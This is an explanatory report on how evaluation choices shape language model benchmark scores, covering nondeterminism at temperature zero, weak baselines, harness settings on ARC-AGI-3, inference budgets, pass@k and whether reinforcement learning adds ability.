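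The order of addition can change the total in this format. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again after rounding.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split long sums among many parallel units. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, how many share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of questions they process together. Changing the order slightly changes the sum. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a tiny difference can change its choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same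 question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model continued with "have" instead. Every later token depends on that word, and after thousands of tokens the two chains of thought may reach different answers.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model at a temperature of zero on 12 hardware configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. They repeated the experiment in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits.

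| Standard deviation of the score across 12 configurations, in points | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points on 30 questions means that the best and worst configurations differed by at least six questions, or 20 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model with random sampling, the standard deviation between runs was 6.3 points. A temperature of zero therefore gave no protection against chance in this case, and anyone who ran the test only once would not have seen the variation. This is also a likely reason why Potamitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much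 at a temperature of zero as at 0.7.

The number of tokens per AIME answer also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This variation can distort the results of papers that present shorter reasoning as an improvement. On MATH-500, more than 90% of this model's answers diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding adds variance when testers sample at random and average over many runs, but their evidence is thin. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, averages of 16 runs had a standard deviation between configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the figures were 0.4 and 0.7. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, random sampling alone would produce similar figures, 1.6 for 16 runs and 0.8 for 64. Rounding seems mainly to replace one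 set of random draws with another. A fixed seed then no longer reproduces a run, but error bars from repeated runs already include the effect. Chance may also explain much of the spread between the five computing clusters, since chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of five ten-run averages by about 4 points.

For most tests, Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs, reported with the average score, average length and error bars. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32, which takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in BF16 and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when they used it. They did not test models above 70 billion parameters. Outsiders who test a commercial model over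 the internet usually can't choose the number format or the hardware.

### Retesting published training methods

After measuring these effects, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models alongside the models they started from. They used one evaluation package on one type of rented machine, with a suitable chat template and the best sampling settings for each model. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three times on the mathematics tests MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Most of the published models had been trained with reinforcement learning. Others had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here written by larger models. The table shows some of the average scores. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "Instruct" marks Alibaba's own versions trained to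 follow instructions.

| Average pass@1, in percent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
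| **Qwen2.5-7B (starting point)** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker (supervised, from Instruct) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the retest, its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, only slightly above the 28.7% of the model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that two other methods, STILL-3 and Light-R1, also showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR did improve in the retest, gaining 8.3 points on AIME 2024 (about three times the standard error from run-to-run variation) and 8.0 points on AIME 2025.

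Reinforcement learning helped the models that had not yet learned from worked solutions. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points, and SimpleRL-Zoo raised the general Qwen2.5-7B's score by 13. But Alibaba's Instruct versions of these models scored about as high or higher on that test. A paper that reports only the gain over the base model leaves out that a better version of the same model was already available.

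Open Reasoner Zero beat the Instruct version on five of the six tests, including MATH-500 (84% to 77%) and OlympiadBench (48% to 39%). Hochlehnert and colleagues say it won by large margins on all six, but their table shows it behind on Minerva, 31.6% to 34.9%.

They also compared the two AIME exams to check for overfitting, which means that a method has adapted to familiar test questions and works less well on others. The 2025 exam was harder for most models, trained or not, so a lower score on it is not evidence of overfitting, and comparing gains is more useful. LIMR scored 10.0 points above its starting model on the 2024 exam but 0.9 below it on the 2025 exam. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. OpenThinker's gain over the Instruct model was just over 18 points on both.

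The contrast is consistent with overfitting, but each exam has only 30 problems, and the starting model for LIMR and Oat-Zero solved under 9% of the 2025 exam. A gain cannot be measured on problems that neither model can solve. The case for overfitting is weak for FastCuRL, which Hochlehnert and colleagues count among the overfitted models, because it still gained 4.7 points on the 2025 exam, more than twice the standard error from variation between runs.

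Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than reinforcement learning, but their comparison doesn't isolate the two methods. The supervised models imitated much stronger models, while the others learned from rewards for their own attempts. R1-Distill had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which left less for further training to add. The retested models were all small and from 2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading laboratories in late 2026.

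Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same data to check two other published findings. They found that wrong answers did tend to be longer than right ones, even among answers that finished well within the output limit. They found no consistent sign that training for reasoning makes a model's solutions less varied, so that pass@k falls while pass@1 rises.

### When the starting score is too low

A developer can exaggerate a gain by testing the old model badly, even without overstating the new model's score. The problem is older than reasoning models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers on partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow. The papers claimed that machine learning solved these equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated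 how well the standard methods performed.

Chandak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. The papers included one on training a model with a single example, three on rewarding a model for its own confidence, and one that reported gains even from random rewards. They compared the papers' baselines with scores from Alibaba and from standardized tests such as the one by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' baselines were much lower. In several cases, the trained model's published score was below a properly measured score for the same model before training. Chandak and colleagues concluded that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

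For example, the paper on random rewards reported a baseline of 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. A reader who checked this figure objected that the two results came from different set-ups. The set-up that gave 64.3% might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. The reader also found 49% believable because Alibaba's own report gave only 55.4%.

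Chandak and colleagues replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH collection, not for MATH-500, on which two other papers had also found about 64%. They agreed that it would be better to retest every model in the same set-up, but as far as they knew, the trained models were not available. They asked whether training can be said to improve reasoning if changing the settings also raises the score. The reader came to think that the seven papers had provided too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker criticism than saying the gains were false.

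A better test set-up will probably help the model from before reinforcement learning more than the trained one, because the training also teaches a model to give its answer in the expected format. The trained model therefore has less to gain from better prompts and answer extraction. But whether this happens in a particular case has to be tested. Oat-Zero was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its 15-point gain on MATH-500 survived when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both models in the same set-up. Stoltz and colleagues describe the work of Chandak and colleagues as a failed replication, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models.

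### One set-up for all models, or the best one for each?

Hochlehnert and colleagues want everyone to use the same software and hardware, and they published their own software so that others can rerun the tests on rented machines. They make an exception for temperature and top-p, which they recommend tuning separately for each model and then keeping fixed for every test. They also recommend that output limits be long enough for complete solutions, that answer checkers accept equivalent expressions, and that researchers release their code, prompts and model outputs.

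Identical settings can favour one model, so there is a case for tuning them separately for each. A temperature that suits one model may handicap another, and a chat template helps an instruction-following model but may hinder a base model. But tuning on the test itself rewards luck. If 11 temperatures are equally good and the average score at each has a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest of the 11 averages should exceed the true score by about 2.5 points. Tuning on separate questions, such as an earlier year's exam, avoids this. Both models also need the same amount of tuning, or the developer's own model will have an advantage.

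The dispute is sharper for agents, models that act in many steps and respond to the results. Their set-up includes a memory of earlier steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans were able to solve all the test games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

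In July 2026, OpenAI challenged the foundation's standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and summarized old messages instead of deleting them (a method called "compaction"), the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because its products do.

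According to the technology news site The Decoder, the foundation replied that a fair comparison needs a standard approach without settings specific to one provider. When it launched the benchmark in March, the foundation had given another reason, that it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. The Decoder described a supporting experiment with Duke University, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-made software around the model and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

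That experiment is good evidence against software written for particular games, but retained reasoning and compaction are not specific to any game. Human players can also remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The better argument for the standard set-up is that providers offer different memory features. With those features switched on, the test compares whole products, and a difference in scores may come from the memory system as much as from the model.

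In September the foundation began to publish both scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's features. With the adapted set-up, the model's reasoning effort setting, which controls how much it reasons, had little effect on the score. Across six effort levels, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard set-up.

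The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the effect of the harness, the software around a model. Similar memory features had raised GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so the near-perfect score also needed a better model.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but only with the adapted set-up. The adapted scores are useful to someone who wants to buy a complete system, but the standard scores are the relevant ones for claims about which model performs better with only its own notes to rely on.

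Readers can easily compare scores from the standard and adapted set-ups without noticing. ARC Prize's results list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 with the standard set-up and 99.95% for GPT-6 with the adapted one. When both models use the standard set-up, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph without naming the set-up there.

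### Comparison tables assembled from several sources

Launch announcements usually compare a new model with its rivals in a single table, which looks like the result of one experiment. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the same week of September 2026. Google and Meta state in their methods notes that they took many competitors' scores from public leaderboards or from the competitors themselves. For one benchmark, OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has four consecutive figures identical to Anthropic's, which Marie reads as strong evidence of copying.

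Some of the tables contradict one another. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. The models rank in the same order in both tables, but the gap between them is half as wide in Meta's. Marie suspects that the two companies used different benchmark versions, tools, computing budgets or scoring. A company that compared its own model's score from Meta's set-up with a rival's score from Anthropic's could report a gain of more than 20 points even if the models were equally good.

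Marie doesn't object to quoting published scores if the source is clear and the conditions match. Reuse can be fairer than a hasty retest by a competitor who doesn't know how to set the model up. The bias comes from unequal effort. For example, a company may test its new model with the latest software and the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with results that rivals obtained with older software and lower settings.

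On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, whether Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra ranks higher depends on which company's score for Opus 5 is used. Anthropic and Google list Opus 5 at 75.4%, while Meta lists it at 68.3%. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is about three points behind Anthropic and Google's figure for Opus 5 but about four points ahead of Meta's.

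## How much computation did the score take?

A developer can raise a model's score without changing the model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on AIME rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in the more expensive of two test runs, and less in the cheaper one.

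Newer models depend on the budget too, as GPT-6 Astra's scores at different effort settings on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3 showed.

### Longer chains, repeated attempts and search

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's possible responses to a question as a tree. Each choice of token is a fork, and each complete response is a branch followed to its end. A tester can use extra computation to follow one branch further, sample many complete branches, or compare unfinished ones.

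Following one branch further means a longer chain of thought. *s1* (2025) lengthened the chain by "budget forcing", in which the software blocks the token that would end the reasoning, so the model has to continue. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, which is weak evidence by itself. The context window, the maximum text a model can handle at once, limits the chain's length. When *s1* instead prompted the model to use up to 512 steps, 12 of the 30 responses overran the window and the score dropped sharply. A longer chain also gives little protection against an early mistake, such as misreading the problem, because no alternative solution is under way and the model has to correct the mistake within the same chain.

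Repeated attempts produce several candidate answers, so some method has to choose among them. A majority vote picks the most frequent final answer. A checker tests or scores each answer, and can be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or a second model trained to judge quality.

The more attempts a model makes, the more chances an imperfect checker has to accept a wrong answer. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are right, and that the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. After 100 attempts, it will almost certainly have accepted at least one answer, but an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. Hariri and colleagues describe a related failure when a trained model scores the answers and the highest-scoring one is selected. As the number of attempts grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one that the scorer overrates, and accuracy can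 fall.

Search uses the computation earlier, on partial solutions. The software keeps several unfinished solutions, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. The score may come from a model trained to estimate the chance of success, or from completing each partial solution several times to see how it turns out. Search can be more efficient than independent attempts if the scores are accurate. But if the software drops every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, later computation can't recover that answer. Dropping a partial solution is safe only if a check proves that no continuation can succeed, and trained scorers generally can't prove this.

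Many systems combine these methods, so two models that both used "a million tokens per question" may have used quite different procedures. Hariri and colleagues want reports to describe the whole procedure, including the selection rule, the stopping rule and the computation used by any checker.

### What a score from 64 attempts can mean

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%.

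Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the simpler formula would give 67%. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, while the estimator above is right on average whenever n is at least k. Researchers then average the estimates over all the questions.

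Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. It is a fair measure when a reliable checker exists, as with formal proofs, but a poor measure of what a user would get from a single reply. A majority vote, by contrast, produces one answer. The table compares pass@k, majority vote and the plain average on three invented questions.

| Model's answers to the question | Average of 64 attempts | Majority vote of 64 | pass@64 |
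|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, one wrong answer 40% | 60% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Right 40% of the time, no wrong answer above 5% | 40% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Right 10% of the time, one wrong answer 50% | 10% | nearly 0% | 99.9% |

Papers label these figures avg@64, cons@64 or maj@64, and pass@64. Avg@64 is pass@1 measured more precisely, whereas the other two give the model 64 chances. Majority voting helps when the right answer is the most common one and hurts when a wrong answer is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved at least once kept growing as the number of attempts rose by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, voting and trained scorers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

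A large k also rewards guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time.

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its chart of AIME 2025 results extended the bars for xAI's own models to show majority-vote scores over 64 attempts, but gave OpenAI's o3-mini only its single-attempt score. Anyone who compared the full heights of the bars was therefore comparing 64 attempts with one. OpenAI employees objected, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. But OpenAI's charts had compared its own models with one another, and a precedent would not make the scores in xAI's chart comparable.

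### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most thorough study of how budgets affect current benchmarks. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They added results that AISI had already collected on two hacking benchmarks, for ten models on one and five on the other. The study covers twelve models in total, all older than today's leading ones.

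The limits count everything a model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Once an attempt exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if three in a row were equivalent. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it also received feedback on whether the answer was right, or a partial score on HealthBench, and it stopped once it succeeded.

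The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's limit. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the top of the usual range. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its slope at the limit is under one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Limit in the study | Gain, points | Models still improving at the limit |
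|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
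| Hacking exercises | 71 | – | 50 million | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The score on Terminal-Bench rose by 1.3 points, but its limit was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range, so the gain amounts to about 9 points per tenfold increase. The gain is much larger from a different starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

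The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam averaged about 12 points but differed greatly between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The scoring was also generous, because an attempt earned credit if any submission was right, even when the model did not know which one was right and later replaced it with a wrong answer. Scores without feedback therefore resemble pass@k more than pass@1. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

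Allowing models to resubmit answers raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where a real checker exists, as when a programmer runs tests, but less so for open-ended expert questions. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback is evidence that a model can find an answer when someone who already knows it rejects the model's wrong attempts.

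Newer models gained more from large budgets, and the researchers looked at individual tasks to find out why. They counted a task as "unlocked" if a model succeeded in at least two separate attempts. Later generations unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out the single network attack. They also solved the unlocked tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, and needed fewer output tokens on every benchmark except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the progress was in which tasks the models could solve and how reliably they solved them, and a test with a small budget can miss that progress.

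McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a fixed number of tokens works better as one long attempt or ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one attempt with the full budget succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts succeeded 60.6% of the time when each had a tenth of the budget. On FrontierMath, the rates were 62.5% and 65.3%, and splitting the budget lowered the success rate for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. These comparisons are biased towards splitting because they assume that someone can pick out the successful attempt.

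Token limits also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

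The study used one simple set-up for all models, so a flat curve may be due to the set-up rather than the model. HealthBench curves, for instance, may have flattened because the grading model could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

### Rankings under tight output limits

An output limit that is too small can change which model scores highest. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four downloadable models with seven output limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model answered the questions in GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond at a temperature of zero, for a total of 56,476 answers.

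On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 beat GPT-OSS by 62.4% to 48.6% with a limit of 256 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS beat Qwen3, the runner-up, by 94.9% to 91.7%. Both leads are too large to be chance. The evidence that the token limit changes the ranking is weaker on MATH-500, where Llama 3.3 was clearly ahead at 1,024 tokens but GPT-OSS's lead at 4,096, 70.8% to 67.1%, could be luck. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model led at 512 tokens with 21.2%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so at that limit the test mainly measured which model finished its answers.

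Guedes de Souza and Panisson recognise the problem. Even a 4,096-token limit cut off Qwen3 on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3. GPT-OSS led on the full MATH-500 test, but Qwen3 came first, with 86.7%, on the questions that all four models finished. Which ranking matters depends on whether the user will impose such a limit.

They also report that between 3% and 19% of a model's answers went from right to wrong as the limit rose, even when they counted only finished answers, and they attribute this to "overthinking". That explanation is hard to accept because the prompts did not mention the limit, so raising it should not have changed how a model reasoned. If the runs had been fully repeatable, an answer that finished within 512 tokens would have been word for word the same with a limit of 4,096. The changes more likely come from the variation between runs that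 persists at a temperature of zero. Two of the models also ran on more than one provider's computers, which may have added to that variation.

The study covers only four models, and its highest token limit is far below the 32,768 tokens that some developers allowed small reasoning models in 2025. It is good evidence that tight limits distort rankings, but it doesn't show that rankings keep changing once every model has enough tokens to finish.

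Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that accuracy on GSM8K rose steeply with the token limit and then levelled off. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024. Raising the limit to 4,096 didn't improve the score, and the average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. A higher limit adds little computation when, as here, most answers end well before reaching it.

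In another experiment, Verma turned on the reasoning mode and used the prompt to ask for a certain amount of reasoning. The number of tokens rose, though not in line with the request, and accuracy did not improve.

| Reasoning requested, tokens | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
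| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Verma concludes that a larger request changed neither the length of the reasoning nor the answers, but the smaller model's reasoning grew 70% longer. The flat accuracy doesn't conflict with AISI's results, because GSM8K is easy for these models and left them little room to improve, while the gains in AISI's study were on much harder questions.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or save attempts?

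Extra attempts are also central to a dispute about training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, rewards a model when software confirms its answer. It raises pass@1 on mathematics and programming tests, and developers often describe the gain as better reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models at large values of k. They concluded that the trained models remained within the limits of their base models. On this view, training "sharpens" the model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already have found with enough attempts.

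Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it solves half of them 90% of the time and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Whether training appears to have improved the model therefore depends on how many attempts the score allows.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how this could happen. The training learns from the model's own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from problems the model never solves. The model's attempts also become less varied, and rare solutions may disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found this damage among problems that the base model could solve only through repeated attempts, and it appeared in all three training runs, each with a different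 seed. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues had found no consistent loss of variety in the small models they retested.

Several replies report that training can also add to what a model can solve:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Restricting the training to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.
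- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) got opposite results from two training procedures. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpened models that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning improved on both pass@1 and pass@32.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

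*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds newer support for the sharpening view. It examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic and concluded that training changed the models' outputs but not these representations. Arithmetic errors are a narrow sample of what happens inside a model, so the result can't settle whether the sharpening view holds in general.

The results best fit a middle position. They suggest that training can bring new problems within reach, especially early on and when the model has not already been trained on the solutions, but that much of the later gain in pass@1 comes from more reliably solving problems already within reach. Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit they found might come from how current methods explore, so better methods might overcome it.

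Part of the disagreement is about what "new ability" means. A model that samples at random gives almost every text some small probability, so hardly any solution is impossible for a base model. If the chance of success is one in 10,000, all 1,024 attempts will fail about 90% of the time, and researchers will call the problem unsolvable. "New ability" therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated number of attempts. If training raises the chance of success to one in two, most users would say that the model had learned to solve the problem.

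A base model and its trained version need the same number of attempts for their scores to be comparable. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a recurring practice of giving the trained model many attempts and the base model one or five. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, comparing one attempt with many could make it seem to improve from 10% to 99.9% even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues ask for the whole curve of accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, with a measure of its variation.

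Two models given the same number of attempts, k, may still use different amounts of computation. Training often makes chains of thought longer, and a trained model that writes ten times as many tokens per attempt gets ten times the token budget at the same k. Comparing models at equal token totals shows which one to use in practice, while comparing them at equal k shows what training added.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison at large k because they help a weak base model more than a strong trained one. Tu and colleagues discuss CoT-pass@k, a stricter measure that requires a valid chain of thought as well as a right answer. It often shows larger gains from training than pass@k does.

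### Tokens, money or time

In 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers stop summarising a model with one number and instead show curves of performance against inference compute. Brown also asked for benchmarks and companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar recommendation and add that models of different generations should be compared at equal budgets over a wide range.

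Measuring how a score changes with the token budget can take a lot of computation. On Humanity's Last Exam alone, the limits in AISI's study allowed for up to 30 billion tokens, though most attempts ended much earlier. But a curve doesn't require a new experiment for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so one long attempt supplied the result for every smaller budget. In the same way, 64 recorded attempts give pass@k for every k up to 64. METR warns that this shortcut can mislead because a person or a model that knows the deadline may work differently. A model told to finish within 100,000 tokens might do better than the first 100,000 tokens of a longer attempt suggest.

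A developer who can't measure the full curve can at least report whether the score was still rising at the budget limit. METR describes the common practice of raising the budget until the score levels off, then reporting that score. This works on GSM8K, but on tasks such as AISI's hacking exercises, no model's score had leveled off by 50 million tokens.

Researchers also have to decide what to put on the horizontal axis. Tokens are easy to count, but their prices vary. If one model needs 2 million tokens at $5 per million and another needs 4 million at $1 per million, the first uses half as many tokens but costs two and a half times as much. Input tokens are usually cheaper than output tokens, and in long tasks the model may reread the same material at every step. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate some of the usual budgets because published tests limit output tokens, turns or hours.

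Reporting computation in money lets readers compare different models and methods, and the figure can include the cost of checkers and experiments. METR discusses cost-of-pass, which is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An attempt that costs $1 and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $2, while one that costs 10 cents and succeeds one time in ten has a cost-of-pass of $1. The measure assumes that someone can recognise a success, and it goes out of date whenever a provider changes its prices. Running time matters to a user waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and how busy it is. Ten attempts run in parallel can take no longer than one, but they cost ten times as much.

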